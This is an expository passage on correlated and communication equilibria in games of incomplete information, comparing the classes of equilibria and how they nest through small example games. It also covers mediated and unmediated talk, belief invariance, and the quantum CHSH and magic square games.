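In the guessing game, the target outcome is a Bayesian solution, since it comes from an ANFCE and is therefore obedient.

It is not a communication equilibrium, because type A can pose as type B to learn player 2's action. If both types report B ($\psi(A) = \psi(B) = B$) and player 1 obeys the recommendations, player 1's average payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

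No other rule that relies on reports can give both types 1/2 either. Let $g_A$ be the probability that player 1 matches player 2 if she reports type A and then guesses player 2's more likely action after each recommendation, and define $g_B$ likewise for a report of type B. Player 2 has only two actions, so this guess is right at least half the time, and type A never does better by playing 0 than by guessing this way.

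If both types are honest and obedient in equilibrium, type A expects $g_A$ and type B expects $g_B/2$. By lying, type A could get $g_B$ and type B could get $g_A/2$. Truthfulness requires $g_A \ge g_B$ for type A and $g_B \ge g_A$ for type B, so the two must be equal. Type A's expected payoff is therefore twice type B's in every communication equilibrium, as it is in every SFCE. Bayesian solutions, like ANFCEs, allow every pair of payoffs from 1/2 to 1 for type A and from 1/4 to 1/2 for type B.

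| | Highest expected payoff in the matching game | Can it produce the guessing game's target outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| **SFCE** | 3/4 | No |
| **ANFCE** | 3/4 | Yes |
| **Communication equilibrium** | 1 | No |
| **Bayesian solution** | 1 | Yes |

### Replacing the mediator with conversation

The mediator in a communication equilibrium has to collect every player's private information, keep it confidential, make the random draw honestly and tell each player only her own part of the result. Competing firms might not trust anyone with information about their costs, so it is natural to ask whether the players could get the same outcomes by talking to one another.

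By the revelation principle, a mediator who knew the players' types could simulate any conversation between them and recommend the actions it would have led to. Every equilibrium of a game preceded by a round of conversation therefore produces a communication equilibrium of the original game. The concept is useful even where no trustworthy mediator exists, because it sets a limit on what players can achieve through any form of talk.

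Players can sometimes reach that limit easily by talking. In the matching game, each player can announce her type. If both announce type 1, player 1 plays 1 and player 2 plays 0. Otherwise, both play 0. They win every time, and neither has a reason to lie.

Two players cannot always replace a mediator with conversation, even without private information. In chicken, a mediator can give each player an expected payoff of 5. Suppose instead that the players talk, can toss private coins as they do, and hear everything the other says. Afterwards, both know the whole conversation, and given that conversation, whatever else each knows is independent of what else the other knows. They must then play a Nash equilibrium, so conversation can produce only a lottery over Nash equilibria, and no such lottery gives both players 5.

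With more players, some can talk without the others hearing. In *Universal Mechanisms*, Forges (1990) constructs a scheme of plain conversation that works for every game of incomplete information with at least four players. If the players can achieve certain payoffs with some communication mechanism, they can also achieve them in a correlated equilibrium of the game with this conversation added. The players need only finitely many messages.

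Under this theorem, a correlated equilibrium may still need a correlation device, but nobody has to trust the device with a secret. The usual reason for requiring four players is that a player can then receive the same coded message from three others. If one sender changes the message, the receiver follows the version that the other two sent.

Removing the device as well requires further conditions. *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* shows that conversation alone can produce every communication equilibrium if there are at least five players, every type profile has positive probability, and all probabilities and payoffs are rational numbers. The result holds for sequential equilibrium, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium that also requires players to act sensibly after unexpected events, such as another player breaking off the conversation.

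A less demanding approach keeps a mediator but simplifies the mediator's job. *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* shows that a single round of mediated talk can generate any correlated distribution whose probabilities are rational numbers, in a way that no single player can manipulate. The method extends to communication equilibria.

A three-by-three table is enough to do this for chicken. Each player secretly picks 1, 2 or 3 at random and gives the number to a machine, which publicly announces the letter in the matching cell:

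| | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 picks 2 | Player 2 picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks 1** | a | a | c |
| **Player 1 picks 2** | a | b | b |
| **Player 1 picks 3** | c | b | c |

Player 1 yields if the announced letter appears twice in her row and dares if it appears once. Player 2 does the same with her column. If both pick 1, for example, the machine announces "a", which appears twice in the first row and twice in the first column, so both yield.

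Each row and each column contains one cell in which both yield, one in which only player 1 dares, and one in which only player 2 dares. If one player picks her number at random, the other therefore cannot change the odds through her own choice. A player who should dare knows that the other will yield, and a player who should yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare. These are the same beliefs as in the mediator's equilibrium, so both players follow the rule and each expects a payoff of 5. The machine does not randomize or send private advice, but it must keep the two numbers secret until the players have acted.

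Two players can also do without a mediator if they can use physical objects, such as sealed urns, to make a random draw that neither can inspect or alter. Cryptography can serve the same purpose if neither player has the computing power to break the other's codes.

Mitusch and Strausz (2004) study a principal and an agent who can only exchange messages. The principal needs the agent's information before acting, but cannot fully commit in advance to how she will use it. A mediator who gathers the information and makes non-binding proposals strictly helps if and only if a conflict of interest is possible but not too likely. The mediator can reveal part of the agent's information more effectively than the agent can, because a mediator can add noise to an honest report after receiving it, while an agent who adds noise to her own message must be willing to send each version of it.

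Communication equilibria can also arise as limits of strategies that involve no communication. Suppose that two players learn the same number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and want to choose the same side of the road. Both could choose left or right according to the same binary digit of the number, such as the hundredth or the thousandth. The later the digit, the more rapidly the choice alternates as the number changes. In the limit, each player chooses as if at random, with equal probability of left and right whatever the number is, yet their choices always match. No independent strategies can produce this behaviour, but a mediator can, by tossing one coin for both players.

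Carbonell-Nicolau proves a general result of this kind for games with infinitely many types and actions. For suitable finite approximations to such a game, limits of their Bayes Nash equilibria are communication equilibria of the infinite game, but they need not be Bayes Nash equilibria. They also need not be correlated equilibria under Stinchcombe's definition. The proof requires compact sets of types and actions, such as closed intervals, and payoffs that vary continuously with the actions. An analyst who treats a very fine grid of types as continuous may therefore need communication equilibrium to describe the limit of independent play.

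## How the classes nest

With every class written as a set of type-wise distributions, comparing the definitions means asking which sets contain which. For a given Bayesian game, let $\Pi_{SF}$ and $\Pi_{ANF}$ be the type-wise distributions that SFCEs and ANFCEs produce, $\Pi_{Com}$ the communication equilibria and $\Pi_{BS}$ the Bayesian solutions. In every game,

$$\Pi_{SF} \subseteq \Pi_{ANF} \cap \Pi_{Com} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pi_{ANF} \cup \Pi_{Com} \subseteq \Pi_{BS}.$$

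SFCEs form the smallest set and Bayesian solutions the largest. ANFCEs and communication equilibria lie between them, and neither of these two sets contains the other in general. (For coarse equilibria, where players must decide whether to obey before hearing the advice, the strategic form gives a larger set than the agent normal form.)

### The four inclusions

Fujii characterizes each class by two features:

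| Class | Incentive constraint | Must it be strategy-representable? |
|---|---|---|
| **SFCE** | No gain from switching plans after seeing a whole plan | Yes |
| **ANFCE** | No gain from disobeying after seeing one action | Yes |
| **Communication equilibrium** | No gain from lying, disobeying or doing both | No |
| **Bayesian solution** | No gain from disobeying after seeing one action | No |

Every ANFCE is a Bayesian solution, because an ANFCE must satisfy the same incentive constraint and also be representable. Every communication equilibrium is a Bayesian solution too, because its incentive constraint also ensures that players who report honestly cannot gain by disobeying. Every SFCE is an ANFCE, because a player who sees her whole plan can ignore the entries for her other types.

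It is less obvious that every SFCE is a communication equilibrium, since the mediator in an SFCE never asks the players anything. Let $\sigma$ be an SFCE and let $\pi = \eta(\sigma)$. A mediator who wants to turn reports into recommendations according to $\pi$ can draw a profile of plans from $\sigma$ and give each player only the entry for the type she reports. If player $i$ has type $\theta_i$ but reports $\psi(\theta_i)$, she hears $s_i(\psi(\theta_i))$. The others still play $s_{-i}(\theta_{-i})$, because their entries do not depend on her report. If she then disobeys according to $\phi$, her expected payoff is

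$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}\big[v_i\big(\theta;\, \phi(\theta_i, s_i(\psi(\theta_i))),\, s_{-i}(\theta_{-i})\big)\big].$$

A player who sees her whole strategy $s_i$ can look up the action it recommends for type $\psi(\theta_i)$ and then apply $\phi$, which gives the deviation $\phi_{SF}(s_i)(\theta_i) = \phi(\theta_i, s_i(\psi(\theta_i)))$. No such deviation is profitable in an SFCE, so no combination of $\psi$ and $\phi$ is profitable either.

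Each of these arguments matches a deviation under one definition with a deviation under another that yields the same payoff. The inclusions therefore also hold for approximate equilibria, with the same $\epsilon$ for both classes.

### The overlap in the middle

A communication equilibrium is always obedient, so it is an ANFCE exactly when it is strategy-representable. The intersection of the two middle classes is therefore the set of communication equilibria that a mediator could also produce by drawing plans. In his slides, Fujii treats this intersection as a fifth class, and four of the five fit in a square:

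| | Strategy-representable | Any type-wise distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Truthful and obedient** | Both an ANFCE and a communication equilibrium | Communication equilibrium |
| **Obedient** | ANFCE | Bayesian solution |

Moving right drops representability, and moving down drops truthfulness. SFCEs lie inside the top left cell.

In that cell, a player who lies about her type cannot change what the other players do and can only get a different entry of her own plan. With the sealed envelopes described earlier, a player opens only the envelope for her actual type in an ANFCE, any one envelope she chooses in the overlap, and all of them in an SFCE.

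### Games that separate the classes

The two small games show that all four inclusions can be strict. The guessing game's target outcome is an ANFCE but not a communication equilibrium, because type A would claim to be type B. The matching game's always-winning outcome is a communication equilibrium but not an ANFCE, because no distribution over plans produces it. Both outcomes are Bayesian solutions, and neither is an SFCE.

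Combining the two games gives a Bayesian solution that is neither an ANFCE nor a communication equilibrium. The players play both games at once and add up their payoffs. Chance draws the types for the two games independently. Player 1 has four types, one for each combination of her types in the two games, and player 2 has two. Each player's action consists of a move in each game. The mediator, who knows all the types, uses separate coin tosses to produce the always-winning outcome in the matching game and the target outcome in the guessing game. Player 1's expected payoff is then 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, and player 2's is 1.

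No player gains by disobeying the advice. Advice about one game carries no information about the other player's move in the other game, and the payoffs from the two games add, so a profitable deviation would have to be profitable in one of the games alone. The combined outcome is therefore a Bayesian solution.

It is not a communication equilibrium, because player 1 can raise her expected payoff to 7/4 by reporting her matching type honestly and always claiming to be type B in the guessing game. It is not an ANFCE either. If some distribution over plans produced it, we could take the entries for those of player 1's types that are type A in the guessing game, keep only the matching-game move in each, and do the same with player 2's entries. The result would be a distribution over plans under which the players always win the matching game, and no such distribution exists.

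### When one borrowed recommendation is not enough

An outcome can be both an ANFCE and a communication equilibrium without being an SFCE. Fujii proves this with a game of which the guessing game is a simplified version. Player 2 has one type, picks a number from 1 to 4, and earns 1 if the two players' numbers differ and 0 if they match. Player 1 is equally likely to have type A, B or C and picks a number from 0 to 4.

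Type A earns 1/2 for playing 0, 1 for matching player 2, and 0 for playing any other number. Types B and C each earn 1/2 for one particular reply to each of player 2's actions, and 0 otherwise. The last two columns below show these replies. The mediator picks one of the four rows with equal probability, and the row gives both players' plans:

| Player 2's action | Player 1's action if type A | If type B | If type C |
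|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Every type of player 1 earns 1/2. The players' actions never match, so player 2 always earns 1. Player 2 and types B and C cannot earn more than this, which leaves type A as the only one who might want to deviate. How well she can do depends on which entries she sees:

| Entries that type A sees | Numbers player 2 might play | Type A's best expected payoff |
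|---|---|---|
| Type A's only | Four | 1/2, from playing 0 |
| Type B's only | Two | 1/2, from playing 0 or guessing |
| Type C's only | Two | 1/2, from playing 0 or guessing |
| Type B's and type C's | One | 1, from matching |

Suppose type A claims to be type B and hears "4". She then knows that player 2 will play 1 or 2, but guessing between them is right only half the time, so it earns no more than playing 0. If she claims to be type C, she learns whether player 2's number is odd or even, which also earns her no more than playing 0. She can report only one type, so she can't combine the two pieces of information, and the outcome is a communication equilibrium. It also comes from plans, so it is an ANFCE.

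With her whole plan in front of her, type A can combine the two clues and match player 2 every time. Player 1's average payoff then rises from 1/2 to

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac23.$$

The mediator cannot avoid this by preparing the plans differently, because type A must always play 0 and player 2's action determines what types B and C must do. These four rows are therefore the only way to produce the outcome, so no SFCE produces it.

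Two types are enough for an example of this kind if a player's own entry is also informative. Let player 2 pick a number from 1 to 4 and always earn 0. Player 1 can bet on "low" (1 or 2), "high", "odd" or "even" and earn 1/2 if she is right, or name the exact number and earn 1 if she is right. Her type does not affect her payoffs. The mediator picks player 2's number at random, tells player 1's first type the correct bet between low and high, and tells her second type the correct bet between odd and even. With only one of these facts, she cannot expect more than 1/2, so neither type gains by disobeying or by posing as the other. If she saw the whole plan, she would know both facts and could earn 1 by naming the number.

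### Where Bayes Nash equilibrium fits

Every BNE is an SFCE, so by the inclusions it belongs to the other three classes as well.

Conversely, a type-wise product distribution that belongs to any of the four classes is a BNE. If $\Pi_{Prod}$ is the set of type-wise product distributions and $\Pi_{BNE}$ the set of BNEs, then

$$\Pi_{SF} \cap \Pi_{Prod} = \Pi_{ANF} \cap \Pi_{Prod} = \Pi_{Com} \cap \Pi_{Prod} = \Pi_{BS} \cap \Pi_{Prod} = \Pi_{BNE}.$$

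Fujii's proof uses only the smallest and largest classes. The smallest class contains every BNE. In the largest class, the obedience condition for a type-wise product distribution is identical to the condition for a BNE in the agent normal form. Because the other classes lie between these two, their type-wise product distributions are also exactly the BNEs.

The differences between the classes disappear because independent advice gives a player no information about the others' actions, and her report cannot affect those actions. The equation applies only to behaviour, not to how the mediator produces it. For example, the earlier four-row table leads to the behaviour of a BNE but is not an SFCE.

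With a public lottery, players can achieve distributions over plans that no single BNE produces. Suppose they agree on several BNEs, and a public draw selects equilibrium $t$ with probability $\lambda_t$. Once everyone knows the result, each player's plan is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by departing from it. If $\sigma^t$ is the distribution over plans in equilibrium $t$, the overall distribution is $\sigma = \sum_t \lambda_t \sigma^t$. A player's gain from any deviation $\phi_{SF}$ under $\sigma$ is the weighted average of her gains from it under each $\sigma^t$. None of these gains is positive, so $\sigma$ is an SFCE.

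Some SFCEs are not public lotteries over BNEs, even in games without private information, such as chicken. In the guessing game, though, every SFCE is a public lottery over BNEs. After reading her plan, player 1 has some belief about player 2's action, and the plan is a best response to that belief for both of her types. Player 2 always earns 0, and so is willing to randomize with the probabilities in that belief. Player 1's plan and this randomization form a BNE, and the SFCE is a lottery over such BNEs.

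### Comparing payoffs instead of distributions

In 1993, Forges compared the classes by the players' expected payoffs. She showed that every SFCE payoff is also both an ANFCE payoff and a communication equilibrium payoff, and that all of these are Bayesian solution payoffs. She also gave games in which the inclusions are strict and in which neither the set of ANFCE payoffs nor the set of communication equilibrium payoffs contains the other. Fujii obtains the same order for type-wise distributions.

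A type-wise distribution determines the players' expected payoffs, so an inclusion between sets of distributions implies the same inclusion between sets of payoffs. The converse fails because different distributions can give the same payoffs. If a class cannot provide certain payoffs, it cannot contain any distribution that yields them, so a difference in payoffs is stronger evidence that two classes differ than a difference in distributions. Fujii uses one of Forges's payoff examples in this way to show that some Bayesian solutions are neither ANFCEs nor communication equilibria.

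In the matching game, payoffs are enough to distinguish communication equilibria from ANFCEs, since only the former can give each player 1. In the guessing game, they are not enough. The target outcome gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1/2 and player 2 a payoff of 0. A public lottery can do the same by choosing the BNE worth 3/4 to player 1 with probability 1/3 and the BNE worth 3/8 with probability 2/3:

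$$\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac34 + \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac38 = \tfrac12.$$

Under the lottery, however, type A expects 2/3 and type B expects 1/3, whereas the target outcome gives each 1/2. This difference disappears when we average over player 1's types.

A small change to the game shows this. Let player 2 earn the same as player 1 when player 1 has type A, and 0 when player 1 has type B. Player 2 still has no reason to disobey in the target outcome, because type A plays 0, which gives both players 1/2 whatever player 2 does. The expected payoffs are now 1/2 for player 1 and 1/4 for player 2. In an SFCE or a communication equilibrium, type A expects twice as much as type B. So if player 1 expects 1/2 on average, type A must expect 2/3, and player 2 then expects 1/3 rather than 1/4.

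Igal Milchtaich proves a general result of this kind in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*. He compares mediators with different limitations, such as not knowing the players' types. If one kind of mediator can produce an equilibrium distribution that another kind cannot, then there is a game in which the first can provide equilibrium payoffs that the second cannot. The proof gives a method for turning an example where the distributions differ into one where the payoffs differ.

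The result does not extend to outcomes that lie in two classes at once. In one of Milchtaich's examples, player 1 has two equally likely types and no choice to make, and player 2 decides whether player 1 gains 1 or loses 1. Player 1's expected payoff is 0 if player 2 learns player 1's type and lets only one type gain, which requires no randomness, or if player 2 tosses a coin, which requires no knowledge of the type. Without randomness or knowledge of the type, player 2 always gives player 1 the same payoff, 1 or −1, so the expected payoff cannot be 0.

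The same complication arises in the middle of the order. Forges gave an example in which an ANFCE and a communication equilibrium are different distributions with the same payoffs, and no SFCE achieves those payoffs. Fujii's three-type game gives a stronger result, because a single distribution belongs to both classes and no SFCE achieves its payoffs of 1/2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Player 2 can expect 1 only if the players' actions never match. Type A then cannot earn 1, so no type of player 1 can earn more than 1/2, and each must earn 1/2 every time for the average to be 1/2. The players must therefore use the plans in the table, whatever the probabilities of the rows. Each row gives player 1 a different plan, so her plan always reveals player 2's action, and type A would disobey.

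### Milchtaich's finer classification

The four classes leave out some distinctions between mediators. Milchtaich sorts equilibrium outcomes by the simplest mediator that can produce them, using three pairs of properties:

| | Weaker property | Stronger property |
|---|---|---|
| **The receiver's own type** | Her message reveals nothing about it | Her message does not depend on it |
| **The other players' types** | Her message reveals nothing about them | Her message does not depend on them |
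| **Chance** | Different players' messages are independent | Messages involve no randomness |

In each of the three rows, a mediator may have the stronger property, only the weaker one, or neither, which makes 27 combinations. In this scheme, SFCEs are the outcomes of mediators whose messages do not depend on anyone's type. For ANFCEs, the message to each player may depend on that player's type but not on the other players' types. Bayesian solutions, which Milchtaich simply calls correlated equilibria, allow any mediator.

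A message can depend on the receiver's type without the mediator knowing that type. Milchtaich repeats an example of Cotter's in which someone hands out a sheet with different instructions in English and French. A reader who knows only English gets different instructions from one who knows only French, although the person who printed the sheet may not know who will read it. This is a more natural setting for the ANFCE than the sealed envelopes, at least when types differ in what they can understand.

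Many of the 27 combinations produce the same outcomes. If incentives are ignored, only 7 distinct classes of behaviour remain. With the obedience condition, there are 14 or 15 classes of equilibrium outcomes, compared with three under complete information (pure, mixed and correlated). The exact number depends on a question Milchtaich leaves open. If one mediator can produce an outcome with messages that reveal nothing about the receiver's own type, and another can produce it with independent messages, it is unclear whether some mediator whose messages do not depend on the receiver's type at all can always produce it too.

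The number grows from 7 to 14 or 15 because incentives add new classes, but only through the first row of the table, which concerns whether the mediator can tell one type of a player something and keep it from another. SFCEs and ANFCEs differ in this way. Milchtaich proves that the properties in the last two rows never conflict with incentives. If an outcome is obedient and a mediator with some of these properties can produce the behaviour, then a mediator with the same properties can produce it as an equilibrium. This is why the test for an ANFCE is simply whether the outcome is representable and obedient.

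The same difference exists among mediators who know everyone's type, where the four-class scheme does not record it. In another of Milchtaich's games, each of two players has type plus or minus, all four pairs are equally likely, and both players always earn the same:

| | Both play L | Both play R | Different actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Types agree** | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Types differ** | 1 | −2 | 0 |

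A player who knows both types should play R if the types agree and L if they differ, whatever the other player does. Suppose the mediator reveals both types to everyone except the minus type of player 1, who learns nothing and is always told to play R. Her expected payoff is 1 from R and only 1/2 from L, so she obeys. If she knew player 2's type, she could match player 2's action every time and expect 3/2. The plus type needs this information to carry out the plan, so the mediator has to give it to her and withhold it from the minus type.

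This outcome is also a communication equilibrium. If the minus type poses as plus to learn player 2's type, the mediator passes the lie on to player 2, who then picks the wrong action, so the minus type gets at most 0. The four-way classification therefore puts the outcome among the communication equilibria that are not ANFCEs, but it does not show that the outcome depends on selective information.

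A message may have to vary with the receiver's type even when it reveals nothing about that type. Milchtaich describes an equilibrium of the same game in which advice to play L raises player 1's estimate that player 2 has type plus from 1/2 to 0.6. For the plus type of player 1, L is worth playing only if this probability is at most 2/3. If a mediator who cannot vary the message with player 1's type instead sends her the advice for both types at once, and both pieces of advice are "L", her estimate rises to about 0.69 and the plus type no longer wants to obey. Milchtaich reports that no other mediator with this limitation succeeds either. Checking this requires solving a linear program with at least 256 variables.

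Milchtaich also argues for including everything up to the Bayesian solutions. Suppose that two types of a player differ only in what they know about the others, and an analyst treats them as a single type. If the two types act differently in a pure-strategy equilibrium, the merged type appears to randomize, and its actions may be correlated with the other players' types. The result is always a Bayesian solution, but it may no longer be a BNE or even an ANFCE. Milchtaich shows that no narrower extension of pure-strategy equilibrium is preserved under every such merger.

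For communication equilibria, the same properties give 15, 16 or 17 classes, always more than for Bayesian solutions. One source of complications is that the mediator needs a response to reports that cannot all be true. In an example due to Dino Gerardi, players 1 and 2 have two types each and only report, while player 3 chooses among four actions. Players 1 and 2 cannot both have their second type, and the other three type pairs are equally likely. For each of these three pairs, the mediator recommends a fixed action to player 3. If both players report their second type, which never happens when they are honest, the mediator must recommend one of two actions with equal probability, one very bad for player 1 and the other very bad for player 2. If either action were more likely, one of the two players would gain by lying.

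## Recommendations that reveal nothing about other players' types

A mediator who knows everyone's type can do two things that one who draws plans without knowing the types cannot: tell one player something about another's type, and make the relation between the players' actions depend on all their types at once. Belief invariance forbids only the first, so it defines a class of outcomes between agent-normal-form correlated equilibria (ANFCEs) and Bayesian solutions. Physicists were studying the same condition in the 1980s, before it appeared in game theory.

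### What a player can infer from advice

A type-wise distribution $\pi$ is belief-invariant if the probability of each recommendation to a player depends only on that player's own type. For every player $i$, type $\theta_i$ and action $a_i$, and for any two lists $\theta_{-i}$ and $\theta_{-i}'$ of the other players' types,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \pi(\theta_i, \theta_{-i};\, a_i, a_{-i}) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}';\, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

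Bayes' rule then gives what player $i$ believes about the others' types after hearing $a_i$:

$$\Pr(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i, a_i) = \rho(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i)\,\frac{\Pr(a_i \mid \theta_i, \theta_{-i})}{\Pr(a_i \mid \theta_i)} = \rho(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i).$$

The fraction equals 1, so the advice does not change her beliefs about the other players' types. She can still learn a great deal from it about what they will do. If every player has only one type, the condition holds automatically.

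Every strategy-representable distribution is belief-invariant, since a plan lists actions only for its owner's types, but Fujii shows that some belief-invariant distributions are not strategy-representable. His example is the distribution that always wins the matching game. No plans can produce it, even though each player is equally likely to be advised to take either action at every type pair.

The coin toss hides the types. Suppose instead that the mediator always tells player 1 to play 0, and tells player 2 to play 1 only when both players have type 1. The players still win every time, but a player 2 who is told to play 1 learns that player 1 has type 1. Vincenzo Auletta and his co-authors compare these two rules in *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information*. They also point out that a mediator could toss the coin and still reveal information about the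 types by announcing whether the actions must match or differ. Even without such an announcement, the secrecy lasts only until the players act, because a player of type 1 who sees that the winning actions differed can work out that the other player also had type 1.

With three or more players, Auletta and colleagues adopt a stronger version of the condition, which requires that no group of players could learn anything about the others' types by pooling their advice. Suppose only player 3 has private information, a type of 0 or 1. The mediator tosses a coin, tells player 1 the result, and tells player 2 the same result if player 3 has type 0 and the opposite result if player 3 has type 1. Neither player learns anything about player 3's type alone, but together they can work it out by comparing what they were told. Representable distributions also satisfy the stronger version, and for two players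 the two versions are the same.

### A game in which secrecy is costly

Belief invariance does not reduce what the players can earn in the matching game, but it greatly reduces what player 1 can earn in the **naming game**. In this game, player 2 has type 1 or 2 with equal probability, makes no choice and always earns 0. Player 1 has a single type, names a number, and earns 1 if it matches player 2's type and 0 otherwise.

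Under a belief-invariant rule, player 1 names 1 with some probability $q$ that is the same for both of player 2's types. The probability of being right is therefore

$$\tfrac12\, q + \tfrac12\,(1 - q) = \tfrac12.$$

A mediator who is allowed to reveal player 2's type tells it to player 1, who then earns 1. This is a Bayesian solution, and it is also a communication equilibrium because player 2 has no reason to lie. Belief invariance therefore rules out some Bayesian solutions and some communication equilibria.

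### The belief-invariant Bayesian solution

A belief-invariant Bayesian solution is a type-wise distribution that is both obedient and belief-invariant. Every ANFCE is one, because it is obedient and representable. Adding truthfulness gives the smaller class of belief-invariant communication equilibria. The three small games tell these classes apart:

| | Player 1's highest payoff in the naming game | Highest payoff in the matching game | Can it produce the guessing game's target outcome? |
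|---|---|---|---|
| **ANFCE** | 1/2 | 3/4 | Yes |
| **Belief-invariant Bayesian solution** | 1/2 | 1 | Yes |
| **Belief-invariant communication equilibrium** | 1/2 | 1 | No |
| **Bayesian solution** | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Belief invariance is easy to confuse with representability, and this may have happened in the early literature. *Five Legitimate Definitions of Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information* (Forges, 1993) singled out belief invariance, under the name "conditional independence property", as an important feature of SFCEs and ANFCEs. The mistake that led Forges to re-examine the definitions in 2006 was probably to assume that any Bayesian solution with this property is an ANFCE. The evidence is indirect. The 2006 paper uses the always-winning distribution as an example, and that distribution is a counterexample to this assumption.

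Belief-invariant advice also preserves players' beliefs about one another's beliefs. The advice does not change a player's beliefs about the others' types, and the others' beliefs about types still depend only on their own types, so her beliefs about their beliefs stay the same. The same reasoning applies at every higher level. In 2015, Qianfeng Tang wrote about the link between these hierarchies of beliefs and the belief-invariant Bayesian solution. The Bergemann–Morris BCE also has a belief-invariant version, for games with a payoff state that the types may not reveal.

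Ehud Lehrer, Dinah Rosenberg and Eran Shmaya used the concept in 2010 to compare sources of information in games where players with identical payoffs receive private signals about an unknown state of nature. One set of signals is at least as good as another if it allows the players at least as high a payoff in every such game. When the players can use any belief-invariant Bayesian solution, this holds exactly when a "non-communicating garbling" turns the first set into the second. A garbling is a random rule for translating one list of signals into another. It is non-communicating if each player's new signal reveals nothing about the others' old signals that her own old signal did not.

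The matching game shows why the choice of solution matters for this comparison. Suppose one group of players learn their own types, while another group hear only the always-winning advice. With belief-invariant solutions, the first group can do at least as well as the second in any common-interest game, because a mediator can turn their types into the advice without giving any player new information about the others' types. With only ANFCEs, the first group win the matching game 3/4 of the time, while the second group always win. In 2013, the same three authors used garblings to study when two sets of signals lead to the same equilibrium outcomes in games where players' interests may differ.

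### The matching game as a physics experiment

Physicists know the matching game as the CHSH game, after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who proposed the experiment behind it in 1969. Two experimenters far apart each receive one of a pair of particles. Each chooses between two measurements and records one of two results. The terms translate directly:

| Bayesian game | Physics |
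|---|---|
| Type | Choice of measurement |
| Action | Result |
| Plan | A list, fixed in advance, of the result each measurement would give |
| Strategy representability | A local hidden variable |
| Belief invariance | No-signalling |

A local hidden variable is information that the particles carry with them and that determines the result of every possible measurement. If it varies at random from pair to pair, it plays the same role as a mediator who draws plans. No-signalling means that the results at one end carry no information about which measurement the other experimenter chose. Otherwise, the experimenters could send messages faster than light.

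To compare what each kind of correlation can achieve, write action 0 as $+1$ and action 1 as $-1$. Let $E_{jk}$ be the average product of the two actions when player 1 has type $j$ and player 2 has type $k$. It is 1 if the actions always agree and $-1$ if they always differ. The probability of winning is then

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac18\, S, \qquad \text{where } S = E_{00} + E_{01} + E_{10} - E_{11}.$$

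Under a fixed profile of plans, player 1's actions are two numbers $A_0$ and $A_1$, and player 2's are $B_0$ and $B_1$, each equal to $1$ or $-1$. In quantum theory, matrices take the place of these numbers. Each matrix still has a square of 1 (the identity), and player 1's matrices commute with player 2's, but $A_0A_1$ need not equal $A_1A_0$. In both cases, multiplying out gives

$$\big(A_0B_0 + A_0B_1 + A_1B_0 - A_1B_1\big)^2 = 4 - (A_0A_1 - A_1A_0)(B_0B_1 - B_1B_0).$$

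For numbers, both differences on the right are zero, so the expression in the large brackets is 2 or $-2$, and $S$ cannot exceed 2. For matrices, each difference can have size up to 2, so the square can be as large as 8, and the maximum of $S$ is $2\sqrt2$. Boris Tsirelson established this quantum limit in 1980. Belief invariance alone allows $S$ to reach 4.

| What the players share | Highest $S$ | Highest probability of winning |
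|---|---|---|
| Plans drawn at random in advance | 2 | 3/4 |
| Entangled particles | $2\sqrt2$ | about 0.854 |
| Any belief-invariant correlation | 4 | 1 |

The players can win with probability 0.854 if they share a pair of particles whose spins are entangled. If both measure the spin along the same direction, they always get opposite results, so player 2 reverses her result before acting on it. When their directions are an angle $\alpha$ apart, their actions agree with probability $(1 + \cos\alpha)/2$. Player 1 measures at 0° if her type is 0 and at 90° if it is 1, while player 2 measures at 45° or −45°. The directions are 45° apart at the three type pairs where the actions must agree, and 135° apart at the pair where they must differ. The players therefore win with probability $(1 + \cos 45°)/2 \approx 0.854$ at every type pair.

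The bound $-2 \le S \le 2$ is a pair of Bell inequalities, and moving the minus sign to each of the other three terms gives three more pairs. *Quantum Advantage in Bayesian Games* (Milchtaich, 2025) explains that when two players have two types and two actions each, a belief-invariant distribution is representable if and only if it satisfies all eight inequalities. Checking them is much easier than solving the linear program for representability. Experimental results have repeatedly violated the inequalities, and Clauser, Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for this line of work.

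In some games, entangled particles let players do as well as they could with any mediator. In the Mermin–Peres magic square game, player 1 learns a row of a three-by-three grid and player 2 learns a column, with all nine pairs equally likely. Each fills in their own three cells with $+1$ or $-1$. Player 1's numbers must multiply to $+1$ and player 2's to $-1$, and the players win if they put the same number in the cell they share. Plans that always won would have to agree on every cell, so they would define a single completed grid. The product of all nine numbers would be $+1$ when computed by rows but $-1$ when computed by columns, so no such grid exists. Plans can therefore win at no more than eight of the nine row–column pairs, whereas two pairs of entangled particles let the players win every time.

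### Quantum correlated equilibria

Auletta and colleagues turn this into an equilibrium concept. A mediator who does not know the types prepares a set of particles in a joint state $\Psi$, gives each player some of them, and suggests a measurement for each type. For type $\theta_i$, the measurement consists of one matrix $M_i^{\theta_i}(a_i)$ for each action. These matrices are positive semidefinite and add up to the identity. If everyone follows the suggestions, the behaviour is

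$$\pi(\theta; a) = \operatorname{tr}\Big[\Psi\,\big(M_1^{\theta_1}(a_1) \otimes \cdots \otimes M_n^{\theta_n}(a_n)\big)\Big].$$

This is a quantum correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to another measurement of her own particles. The behaviour is always belief-invariant, because summing over another player's actions replaces her matrices with the identity, whatever that player's type.

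A mediator has to know both players' types to produce the always-winning distribution, even though neither player learns the other's type. With entangled particles, the players don't have to disclose their types to anyone, but they win the matching game only 85% of the time.

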